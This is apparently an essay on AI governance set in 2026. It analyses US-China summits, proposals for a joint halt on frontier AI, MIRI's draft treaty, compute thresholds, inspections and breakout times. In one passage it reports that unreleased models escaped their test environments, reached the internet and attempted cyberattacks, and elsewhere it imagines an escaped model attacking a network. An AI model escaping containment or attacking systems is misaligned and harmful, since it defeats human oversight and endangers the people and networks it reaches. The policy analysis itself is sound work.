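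Washington and Beijing have little trust in each other, partly because of history. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall describes reminding a counterpart in Beijing in 2026 how slowly the United States and the Soviet Union came to cooperate on nuclear weapons after the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis. The counterpart answered that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union". One remark isn't government policy, but it suggests why a Chinese official might see American arms control as a way to weaken a rival.

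Inspection makes this worse. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare mainly because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see enough to threaten the country's security. The problem is greatest where military and civilian uses look alike and share facilities. Katzke and Futerman accept that this rules out a treaty on AI in general, but they think a superintelligence project would stand out because of its huge data centres. Such a project may become harder to spot if developers learn to spread training over many sites or to use far less compute. China would also have particular reason to worry that American inspectors would learn how far behind it was.

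### What Washington wants

President Trump's government mainly wants to stay ahead in AI. In September 2026 Trump said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and the White House's AI action plan of July 2025 also emphasised national leadership. The idea of a deliberate race predates his second term. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence.

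American officials recognise some dangers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led the talks with China, named weaponisation and runaway AI as risks the two leaders needed to address. But he also called America "the undisputed leader in the world" in AI, as Semafor reported in May. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules he said could constrain the technology (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). American policy is therefore to discuss particular misuses and accidents with China while rejecting limits on how fast American companies develop AI.

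This seems odd at first, because a joint halt that left the United States ahead would suit it better than China. Roussel and colleagues' model also predicts that the leader will be more willing to stop. The simplest explanation is that Trump's government puts the chance of losing control below the tipping point. It may also doubt that it could catch China cheating. Semafor found that even some Americans who favour talks are wary of trusting China. Others think a dialogue could backfire.

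The American public is more cautious about AI than its government. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The Pew Research Center found in February 2026 that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. A future president could support a joint halt without defying public opinion, but voters who want AI to slow down may still oppose letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

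### The talks of 2026

The two governments already had one narrow agreement on AI. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed in Lima that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that Bessent said afterwards the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors". Both governments can oppose terrorists and criminals getting hold of AI without slowing their own AI development.

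In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower frontier development after several incidents in which unreleased models had escaped their test environments, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks. Their calls made a slowdown a possible, more ambitious subject for the coming summit. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, urged both sides to share their concerns about losing control and to start discussing how to slow development, though it did not expect a treaty.

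*AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026) also predicted little agreement. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) thought a sweeping slowdown unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks.

Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and the White House published the results late on 25 September. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, there were three:

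- The two countries would call AI "super intelligence", or SI, which is Trump's preferred name for the technology as a whole.
- They would create an SI Dialogue on "risks and benefits", with the next meeting by November.
- They would set up a communication channel for SI incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War hotline.

Berkowitz adds that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. A hotline can stop a misunderstanding from turning into a crisis, for instance if an American model escapes and attacks a Chinese network. But it is used after something has gone wrong, and it doesn't slow the development of the next model.

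The new name could cause trouble in later negotiations because a ban on "SI" in the White House's sense would cover even a customer service chatbot, while a ban on superintelligence in the usual sense would not affect most AI.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, for the third time that year. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that, according to Trump, they discussed superintelligence and were both very interested, but did not go into a specific definition. It also reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, a phrase too vague for anyone to check compliance. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).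 That is more definite than "minimum guardrails" and broader than the Lima agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But a person who approves an AI system's recommendation in two seconds is also "involved", and neither country can easily see what happens inside the other's command posts.

None of the agreements announced in 2026 limits compute, the size of training runs or the number of data centres. The two governments have agreed to talk, to warn each other and to keep people involved in military decisions, and each can do all of this while training models as fast as it likes. The United States hosts the G20 summit in December, which could give Trump and Xi another chance to meet.

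### Trading throttling for a slowdown

Goldstein and Salib published their proposal in October, between the two autumn summits. They argue that China won't accept permanent second place, so Washington must be prepared to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. America would offer relief from throttling if China accepted a common pace, an exchange they summarize in their subtitle, *Trade Throttling for Pacing*.

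The earlier scores show how it might work. China scored a joint halt at −12 and racing against a halted America at −10. If throttling lowered the score for racing by 5 points, to −15, China would do better to keep the agreement. But China will discount a threat it doesn't believe, and with these scores it would have to see more than a 40% chance that Washington would carry the threat out.

Washington could restrict China's supply of AI hardware or its trade more generally. Hardware is the more natural target, because China has only about a tenth of the world's AI compute and still depends partly on foreign chips. The United States tightened its rules on chip exports just before the Shenzhen meeting, so it is clearly willing to restrict them. But its recent record is inconsistent. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman 2026) describes how Trump let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of advanced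 AI chips to China in August 2025 in return for 15% of the revenue, and by December had also approved the more capable H200. Officials in Beijing could reasonably conclude that Washington will relax its chip controls for money, even if China doesn't slow its AI development.

China has also been preparing to do without American chips. Its internet regulator told companies in 2025 not to buy from Nvidia, and The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argued that China did not even want the chips Trump was offering. That probably overstates China's independence, since a government may reject foreign chips to build up its own industry even if its developers would happily use them. Still, the threat weakens with every good model that Chinese companies train on Chinese chips.

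A wider trade threat would hurt more but is harder to believe, because China can retaliate. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* described China as less dependent on the American market than before and ready to withhold minerals. At the time, American farmers were losing billions of dollars in soybean sales to China. At Shenzhen the two governments discussed tariff cuts on roughly $60 billion of goods and agreed to maintain a trade truce that was due to expire in January. Restricting trade would put all of this at risk, and the American losses would begin immediately, while the benefit would be a lower chance of a disaster that might never happen.

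Beijing must also believe that Washington will lift its controls if China slows down. A control that stays in force either way lowers China's score in every box of the table and gives it no new reason to agree. Trump and Xi left Shenzhen without resolving their dispute over chips and export controls (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). On 2 December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* placed American technology controls between deal-making and robust enforcement, and called a middle path the most likely outcome. A middle path could be the worst choice for this proposal, because the controls would be strict enough to push China towards making its own chips but too negotiable to frighten it into a slowdown.

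The threat to throttle China until it accepts a mutual slowdown is not currently credible, mainly because the American government doesn't want to slow down itself. A president who did want a joint halt could use chips as leverage, and could make a deal more attractive by letting China catch up to an agreed level before both countries stopped. Letting China catch up would end the American lead, which Trump has said he intends to keep.

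## Bringing in the other states

If the United States and China both halted, close to a fifth of the world's AI compute would still be in other countries. That is about 2.7 million of the 15 million H100-equivalents Epoch AI counts worldwide, or 27 times as many as a nine-month training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would need. American companies own much of this hardware, but other governments have jurisdiction over the sites. MIRI estimates that a halt by the two leaders would gain a couple of years, assuming developers elsewhere continue until one of them catches up.

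### Why others might carry on

A middle-sized country gains little by racing against the United States and China, because it will almost certainly lose, but it would gain much more by carrying on alone after they halted. The scores from the two-country race were 10 for winning, −10 for losing and −90 for a loss of control. Suppose a country has a 2% chance of beating both leaders, and whoever finishes first has a 5% chance of losing control. Entering the race then improves the country's average score by about 0.4 points, which may not even cover the cost of the chips. If the leaders halt and the country carries on alone, it averages 5 instead of the 0 it would get from a general halt, a gain about 13 times as large.

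If the country puts the chance of losing control at 20%, carrying on alone scores −10 and it should stop too. But a general halt needs every capable country to see the danger that way. If 20 countries could build a frontier model and each had a 95% chance of staying out, the chance that all 20 would stay out is only 36%. This assumes their decisions are independent, which they wouldn't be. Pressure from two superpowers would hold many countries back at once, and one open defection might lead several others to defect.

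A halt would also make it cheaper to catch up. Abecassis and colleagues project that the hardware for a leading training cluster will cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028, because leading clusters keep getting more powerful. If the leaders stopped in 2026, a follower would need only a cluster as powerful as that year's to match them, and the price of that much computing power would fall every year.

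### What other states hold

Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan matter because AI chip production depends on them. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement says that Taiwan's TSMC depends on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes as stacks of memory placed beside the processor to feed it data. South Korean companies make most of that memory, and Japan supplies machinery and chemicals to chip factories. These countries could stop almost anyone from building a new frontier cluster, but they cannot switch off the chips they have already sold. They would also lose a lot of business in a halt.

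Taiwan is the hardest of the four to include, because China claims it and would not sign a treaty with it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an arrangement from nuclear inspection. Taiwan does not belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has declared itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the inspection agency. A similar arrangement would solve the legal problem, but Taiwan would still have to open its most valuable factories to a body whose decisions Beijing could veto. Many Taiwanese think those factories are one reason other countries would defend the island.

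Other countries matter as hosts of large data centres. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists planned sites of a gigawatt or more outside the United States, China and Europe. The right-hand column below converts their planned power into H100-equivalents at the average efficiency of early 2026, when 15 million H100-equivalents needed about 10 gigawatts.

| Host | Announced capacity (gigawatts) | Approximate H100-equivalents |
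|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 5 | 7.5 million |
| India | 5 | 7.5 million |
| South Korea | 4 | 6 million |
| Canada | 3.6 | 5.4 million |
| Saudi Arabia | 3.5 | 5.3 million |
| Brazil | 2.5 | 3.8 million |

Together these plans would provide more than twice the world's total computing power in January 2026. Many will shrink or fail, and in the forecast all countries outside the United States, China and Europe have only about 11% of world compute by the end of the decade.

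The sites that already have chips or firm orders are much smaller. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reports that G42, an Abu Dhabi company, expects the first 200 megawatts of its campus to start operating in 2026. At the same average efficiency, that would power 300,000 H100-equivalents, which could complete a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's in about three months. Saudi Arabia's state-owned Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *Gulf Data Centre Projects Press Ahead Despite War Risks* (2026). The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that its latest Nvidia order is for 84 megawatts, of which an unnamed American customer will use 50. The remaining 34 megawatts would take about a year and a half to complete the same run.

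War is changing how these sites are laid out. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that after Iran named the Abu Dhabi campus as a target, the Emirates began to replace it with a network of smaller, hardened sites. Anyone enforcing a ban would then have more sites to inspect or attack.

If an American halt displaced developers, the Gulf would be an obvious place for them to go. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, rank the United States and the Emirates as the most competitive places to build data centres, mainly because developers can get power there quickly. They estimate that a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. Even without a halt, uncertainty about American data-centre policy could give Gulf companies an edge, according to Essaid (2026), in *Trump's threat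 on AI data centres could be an opportunity*.

Britain, France, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have nuclear weapons, so nobody could credibly threaten to bomb their data centres. Britain, France and Russia can also veto United Nations sanctions. Most of the seven are far from the frontier of AI development, but France has its own AI developer, Mistral, and India has engineers and large plans to build data centres. Scher and colleagues accept that the permanent members of the Security Council, and other economically or militarily powerful countries, will join only if it serves their interests.

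### A coalition led by Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to agree first and then bring in everyone else. Members would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and holdouts would face export controls on chips and, if necessary, economic sanctions. Members would not have to police outsiders themselves, but they would have to "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures against them.

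Critics object that one holdout could still build superintelligence, and that no country will give up a lead if a less careful one could overtake it. MIRI replies that an agreement can work without every country if its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. The reply is convincing for a country like Saudi Arabia, which imports its AI chips and depends on foreign partners to run them, but less convincing for a country that has already installed enough chips for a forbidden training run.

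The United States has already tried to ration chips without China's help. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Framework, which sorted countries into tiers and limited how many advanced chips most of them could buy. The limits applied to Malaysia, India, Indonesia, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, which had all built their AI plans around getting more compute. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that the rule could push such countries towards a rival AI supply led by China. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

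If the United States and China led a coalition together, a country that Washington refused could no longer turn to Beijing. This would give the coalition enormous power over all other countries, and its offer of access to permitted AI would be worth only as much as the two countries' promise not to withdraw it.

### An agreement begun by middle powers

Other countries could also start without the leaders in AI. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* considers countries that can neither win the race to superintelligence nor stop it alone. Their usual option, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager", is to ally with a superpower and hope that it will respect their sovereignty once superintelligence has made it dominant. This would not protect them if the superpower lost control of its system. The paper therefore proposes a coalition of middle powers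 that would deter anyone, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence.

Such a coalition would have leverage if it included the chip-making countries. Without Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and Korean memory, neither superpower could expand its best clusters for years. But they already have more than 80% of the world's AI compute, and they could keep training with it during an embargo.

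The coalition would also have to survive retaliation. Washington could threaten each member separately with tariffs, a cut-off from American technology or the loss of military protection, and the first to leave would probably get the best terms. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan depend on the United States for their defence. China could put similar pressure on countries that depend on its trade. The members could agree to share the losses and to punish anyone who left, but they would accept either condition only if they greatly feared superintelligence.

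Forethought's essay on the middle powers recommends using the same leverage for nearly the opposite purpose. It predicts that American companies will build superintelligence and warns that the United States could end up producing 99% of the world's output. It advises Britain, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to bargain with Washington, which needs their help to beat China. This is the easier choice for a chip-making country, since it can keep selling chips. But the strategy would also speed up the American effort, and it depends on Washington keeping its side of the bargain after winning.

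A middle-power agreement therefore seems unlikely to stop the leaders through an embargo, but it could still help a halt they chose themselves. If the main chip makers and data centre hosts had already promised to stop whenever Washington and Beijing did, neither leader would have to worry as much about being overtaken.

### A shared project

In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues published a blueprint through the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative for middle-sized economies to build frontier AI together. They use the term "bridge powers" for countries with significant talent, data and compute but too little of each to stay at the frontier alone. Without such a project, they think, these countries will be vulnerable whether or not they rely on American or Chinese models. If they rely on them, the supplier can take their data, withhold its best systems or cut them off. If they avoid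 them, their economies and armed forces fall behind.

The partners would pool computing power in a few core facilities and share the cost of preparing data. Each would contribute money, hardware, data or staff, and the founders would decide whether members got equal rights to the models or rights in proportion to what they put in. The blueprint takes Airbus and Cern as precedents. It argues that even a model close to the frontier would be useful, because it would give members cheap, guaranteed access and a stronger voice in negotiations.

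The blueprint is a plan to build the frontier AI that a halt would prevent. If the project succeeded, a later treaty would have to shut down one more frontier developer, with a dozen or more governments invested in it. Its members could then offer to stop in return for concessions, which they can't do now. But they would need American chips to reach the frontier, so Washington could probably prevent them from getting there.

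The consortium that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed in 2023 is also a shared project, but their plan would ban frontier training everywhere else. A bridge-power project could become such a consortium only if the United States and China agreed to close their own laboratories and join it, and they would presumably hold most of the votes.

### Foreign governments as shareholders

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes giving other countries a share in the existing AI companies. Governments and private investors anywhere, including in rival countries, could buy stock in a leading AI company, with a cap of perhaps 20% for any one country. The host government would promise not to seize the company but would keep the power to regulate it and halt its work. Bostrom argues that this is fairer than nationalisation, because an American state project would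 leave 95.8% of the world's people with no stake.

The shares would carry different voting rights, so ownership could reward countries for joining an agreement. In his illustration, anyone may buy class A shares, which have one vote each, but only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI may buy class B shares, which have ten. If a foreign government held 20% of the company in class A shares and everyone else held class B, the government would receive 20% of the profits but have only 2.4% of the votes. If it accepted the framework and exchanged its shares for class B, it would have 20% of the votes.

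Bostrom admits that shares would not currently persuade America's rivals to give up their own projects, though they might make those projects smaller or less urgent. He thinks shares could be the deciding factor if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing was extremely dangerous. But they could also make a halt harder to agree on, because a government that had put billions into a frontier company would lose money when the company stopped training, and so would have a new reason to vote against stopping. Bostrom also suggests spreading the company's data centres over several countries to protect it from seizure, but more governments would then have to agree to a halt.

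### The fairness objection

Many governments would object that a halt led by the United States and China would legally preserve the two countries' advantage. They would have good grounds under MIRI's draft, which prohibits training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP but would let the leading countries keep models they have already trained with hundreds of times as much compute. No other country could train a model to match them while the agreement lasted, so the dependence that Abecassis and colleagues fear would last just as long.

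The United States and China would also run the system. At first, only they would sit on the Executive Council, and each could veto the decisions of the technical body beneath it. Any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector on site. A university in Brazil with 16 H100s would reach that limit in about 18 days.

Sharing the benefits could answer part of this objection. Other countries would need a guaranteed right to use the best permitted models, preferably on machines in their own territory, so that neither leader could cut them off during a quarrel. They should ask for it early, because once either leader has won the race to superintelligence, it has no reason to share. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the United States and China might both agree in advance to share the gains, because a guaranteed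 20% of the world's power and resources is worth more to each than a 20% chance of all of them. A country with no chance of winning can't offer the leaders that kind of insurance, but it can offer its own restraint, which they need most before the agreement comes into force.

Giving other countries a vote is harder. The draft allows the Council to add members and to invite selected countries into its discussions, and every signatory would have representatives in the division that controls research. But the Council decides by consensus, so any new full member could block a rule change, including an urgent cut to the compute limit. Scher and colleagues prefer a small Council for this reason. One compromise would be to let the other members elect a few representatives who vote on budgets, access and benefits, while a smaller group keeps control of the limits. MIRI's *Summary* says instead that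 the Council may "perhaps ultimately" consist of only the United States and China.

The limits bind the leaders too, which is the best answer to the charge of unfairness. American and Chinese developers would face the same ceiling on new training runs as everyone else, and would have to open their data centres to inspection. They would also give up far more, since they have nearly all the frontier projects. By contrast, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their weapons. Even under equal rules, however, the leaders would still start ahead.

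Whether other countries should accept that depends on what they expect to happen without a deal. If the race continues and Forethought is right about how it ends, most of them will have almost no economic or military weight compared with the winner, so they would be better off with a frozen gap than a growing one. A government that expects AI to remain an ordinary technology, which it can buy or copy a few months late, has much less reason to sign.

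## What an agreement would make states hand over

A government that signs an agreement to halt frontier AI gives up some control over its data centres, and draft agreements differ in how much. It may only have to report where its chips are. It may also have to let foreign inspectors monitor what the chips do, or it may have to move the chips to a supervised site, switch them off or destroy them. Harsher demands generally cost more and are harder to undo, but most of them do little to slow down a government that later changes its mind.

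### Five degrees of surrender

Breakout time is how long a state takes to complete the forbidden system after deciding to break an agreement. For a large model, much of that time is spent on computation. An H100 running at 40% of its rated speed does about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second.

Suppose a state has a data centre with 100,000 H100s and decides, some years into a halt, to train a model with 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, slightly more than GPT-6 Astra's estimated total. The run would take about 290 days. The table shows how the breakout time depends on what the state has already done with its chips.

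| What the state did | Main cost | How it goes back | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared the chips | Rivals know where to spy or strike | Stops reporting | 290 days, perhaps unnoticed |
| Accepted monitoring | Secrets may leak to inspectors | Expels the inspectors | 290 days, with a warning at the start |
| Moved them to a supervised site | Transport, new buildings, lost working time | Seizes the site | 290 days, or longer if the site is abroad |
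| Switched them off | All the services they provided | Restores the power | 290 days plus the restart |
| Destroyed them | About $3 billion of chips, plus the services | Buys or makes new ones | 290 days plus the time to replace them |

Monitoring gives other countries a warning, though it doesn't slow the forbidden run. A state that has only declared a site could be most of the way through a run before anyone noticed. If inspectors work there, the state has to deceive them or throw them out, and throwing them out gives other governments nearly the whole 290 days to respond.

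Switching chips off is a poor choice if the halt lasts for decades. AI chips are typically useful for only a few years, so their owner loses most of their value anyway, while the government can turn them back on whenever it likes. Switching them off makes more sense as a temporary measure, for example while engineers develop better ways to monitor the chips.

Destroying the chips would cost less than one might expect. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, 100,000 would cost about $3.1 billion, and the world's 15 million H100-equivalents about $470 billion. By comparison, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, estimates that companies and governments will spend almost $1 trillion on data centres in 2026 alone. The bigger loss would be everything people now use the chips for, and the buildings and power supplies that companies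 have built around them. America's largest technology companies account for some $670 billion of the 2026 spending, or about 2% of the country's GDP, and would presumably fight any order to scrap what they had bought.

### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's November 2025 draft is the most detailed of the proposals. It relies mainly on declaring, monitoring and moving chips. If inspectors can't establish what some chips are doing, the owner has to switch them off. The draft reserves destruction for broken or surplus chips and for the chips of a country that leaves the agreement.

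Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility. Within 120 days of the agreement's start, each country must find all such clusters and submit a register of their location, type, quantity, serial numbers and network connections. It must then update the register every 90 days. Before moving any AI chips, it must give two weeks' notice and wait for approval. A broken chip counts as a working one until officials have certified its destruction, so a country can't report chips as broken and then repair them elsewhere.

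Owners would keep their property. Large data centres could stay where they are, with monitors installed, while smaller clusters would move to shared sites that their owners could use remotely, much as cloud customers already do. If the US government needed to take chips from their owners, Scher and colleagues suggest it could use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes, and pay compensation.

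The 16-chip limit is consistent with the limits on training. A cluster of that size takes about 18 days to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, where monitoring begins, and about five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, where the ban begins. Scher and colleagues give shorter times, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% of the rated speed. On either estimate, a hobbyist could train a small model without permission but would need years to train a forbidden one.

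The limit gives much less protection against changes to existing models. The draft bans using more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to further train an older model, because by mid-2025 50 to 100 models had already been trained above the new ceiling and people had downloaded many of them. Sixteen unmonitored H100s could pass that lower limit in six months, or in 73 days on MIRI's assumptions. Someone with a legal cluster and a downloaded Chinese model could therefore break this rule long before they could train a forbidden model from scratch.

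For a training run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computation, and use only methods on an approved list. Officials could inspect the model during training and order a pause. They would count low-precision operations in full, so a developer couldn't get under the limit by lowering the precision.

Under the agreement, people could still use the models that exist when it starts, including the versions of ChatGPT available then. Companies could develop narrow systems for uses such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and robotics, and factories could keep making AI chips under supervision. The head of the agreement's technical body could also allow runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for purposes such as safety testing or self-driving cars, unless a member of the Executive Council vetoed them. The strictest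 rule for scientists would be a separate ban on some research into better AI methods and chips.

### Who decides

The United States and China would at first be the only members of the Executive Council, and its consensus rule also covers "challenge inspections", which are visits to undeclared sites that other countries suspect. Either country could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory or block a finding that it had broken the agreement. The draft leaves both countries free to spy on each other and act on what they find, so the Council would probably matter least in disputes between the two, which are the most important ones.

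An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, avoided this problem. It accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and has the same training limits, but its Council has 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten countries elected by the other signatories. A simple majority could order an inspection. The earlier version would also let a monitored training run go ahead if officials did not respond within 30 days. Under the later draft, a run cannot go ahead without a response, because an American and a Chinese inspector both have to sign.

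The change makes sense if the main aim is to get Washington and Beijing to join, because neither would readily let a majority of other countries send inspectors into its military sites. But it means the draft's strongest tool against hidden data centres does not work against the two countries most able to build them.

The two-member Council could keep limits in place more easily than it could tighten them. The head of the technical body could lower a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries accepted it. If someone discovered a way to train dangerous models with much less computing power, either country could restore the old limit by refusing to vote.

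A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to send its chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to places the Council approved, or disable them permanently. Scher and colleagues say they found little precedent for this requirement. If a departing country refused and started training, it could complete a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP on 100,000 chips before its notice expired.

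### A staged start

Scher and colleagues accept that neither the United States nor China is ready to sign, so they sketch a series of smaller steps, which they call hypothetical. The two governments would begin with joint declarations, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on essential services such as power grids and hospitals. They would then set up secure channels, exchange confidential lists of their most important AI systems and data centres each year, and warn each other before large training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them only after taking these steps.

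The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 belongs to the early part of this plan. None of that year's agreements goes as far as the mildest of the five degrees, which would commit each country to tell the other where its data centres are.

Once the full agreement began, governments would start with the biggest clusters. The second column shows how long the smallest cluster in each group would take to complete a forbidden run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

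| Clusters with more than | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Monitoring begins by |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 3 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 29 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 290 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 5 years | Year 2 |

Each deadline comes before the smallest cluster in the group could finish, but larger ones could still finish before it. A cluster of 9,000 chips, for instance, needs only about three days, a week less than its deadline allows. The timetable also conflicts with the draft's text, which gives countries 120 days to bring in every cluster above 16 chips. Two years seems more realistic because the smallest clusters are numerous and hard to find.

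A bigger problem is the number of sites that would need inspectors on the first day. Based on data about known supercomputers, Scher and colleagues expect a small number of facilities to hold most of the world's AI chips. But the very largest sites account for only about 27% of deployed AI compute, so both countries would need trained inspectors ready in many more places before the agreement took effect.

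### How the limits compare

Other proposals set very different limits. Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) sets out a short treaty text that builds on the multinational consortium he had helped to design. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares MIRI's limits with those of three other proposals from 2025: *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues; *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre; and a scheme for a global "pause button", by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues.

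The table gives cluster sizes in H100-equivalents, each counted as 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. The last column shows how many H100s would be enough to break the ban on training within a year.

| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | Training regulated above (FLOP) | Clusters banned above | Clusters regulated above | H100s that could break the training ban in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
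| Miotti's treaty (2023) | 10<sup>24</sup> | 10<sup>21</sup> | No limit | "Large concentrations" | 80 |
| MIRI's draft (2025) | 10<sup>24</sup> | 10<sup>22</sup> | No limit | 16 | 80 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) | 10<sup>25</sup> | No figure | No limit | No figure | 800 |
| *A Narrow Path* (2025) | 10<sup>27</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10,000 | 100 | 80,000 |
| *Keep the Future Human* (2025) | 10<sup>27</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> | 100,000 | 1,000 | 80,000 |

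A ban at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP is much easier to enforce than one at 10<sup>24</sup>, because a violator needs a huge data centre. Under the lower limit, inspectors have to look for groups of as few as 80 chips, which fit into ten ordinary AI servers. But the higher limit permits far more dangerous models. GPT-6 Astra would be legal under both *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* if its developer had a licence.

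The limits on cluster size make those two proposals less similar than they look. The largest cluster that Aguirre would allow could reach his training limit in about 290 days. The largest that *A Narrow Path* would allow would need about eight years, so a developer with one year to train a model could use only about 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

Miotti's 2023 treaty sets the same limit as MIRI's draft but requires more of the countries that already lead. It prohibits them from developing, possessing or using systems above the limit, for civilian or military purposes. The United States and China would have to give up their best models instead of keeping their current advantage, which would answer much of the objection that a halt is unfair to everyone else. But this requirement would be extremely hard to enforce, since anyone with access to a trained model's files can copy them.

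The treaty has few provisions for checking compliance. Countries would report their own large concentrations of chips and promise to negotiate later over inspections and an international agency. The treaty also defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but leading developers now train mostly with shorter formats. Unless officials converted the shorter operations into 32-bit ones, a developer might argue that most of its computation didn't count.

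Only one of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten examine, MIRI's, would move chips into a limited number of monitored sites. Al Ramiah and colleagues would instead combine inspectors with licences built into the chips' software. Aguirre's plan includes approval before training, cryptographic proof of what a developer trained and a way to shut chips down remotely. These methods would let countries keep their data centres where they are, but they depend on chips that a determined government can't tamper with.

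### A slower race to 2040

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, proposed a different approach in *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen et al., 2026). In its scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence by about ten years. They continue to develop more capable AI in the meantime, but at a pace they set together. *AI 2040* presents this scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

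Under the plan described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the project, the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate nearly all the existing ones, and move them to licensed data centres that each side could audit. Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba would continue training models there, under a capability limit that both governments would raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they would pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts and use them to work on controlling superintelligence.

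MIRI's draft limits research, but the AI Futures Project would publish it. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told Axios (*First look*) that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model. Outsiders could then check the companies' safety work, and dozens of companies could catch up with the leaders. But open research would also help anyone with hidden chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, a country that hid 1.5% of its compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, and steady improvement in chips and methods is one reason not to extend the slowdown much further.

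The most unusual part is a threat that the project calls mutually assured compute destruction. Each country could destroy the other's AI chips, but would lose its own by doing so. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* says the plan puts Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. A state that wanted to break out of the agreement would therefore have to use chips next door to its rival.

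This could shorten the response to a violation from months to hours. But Friedman argues that the vulnerable sites could make a crisis worse, because each government might strike or seize the other's chips before it lost its own, perhaps after a false alarm. Nuclear deterrence depends on weapons that can survive a first attack, which these data centres could not do. He also objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, although both governments would have to agree to host a target.

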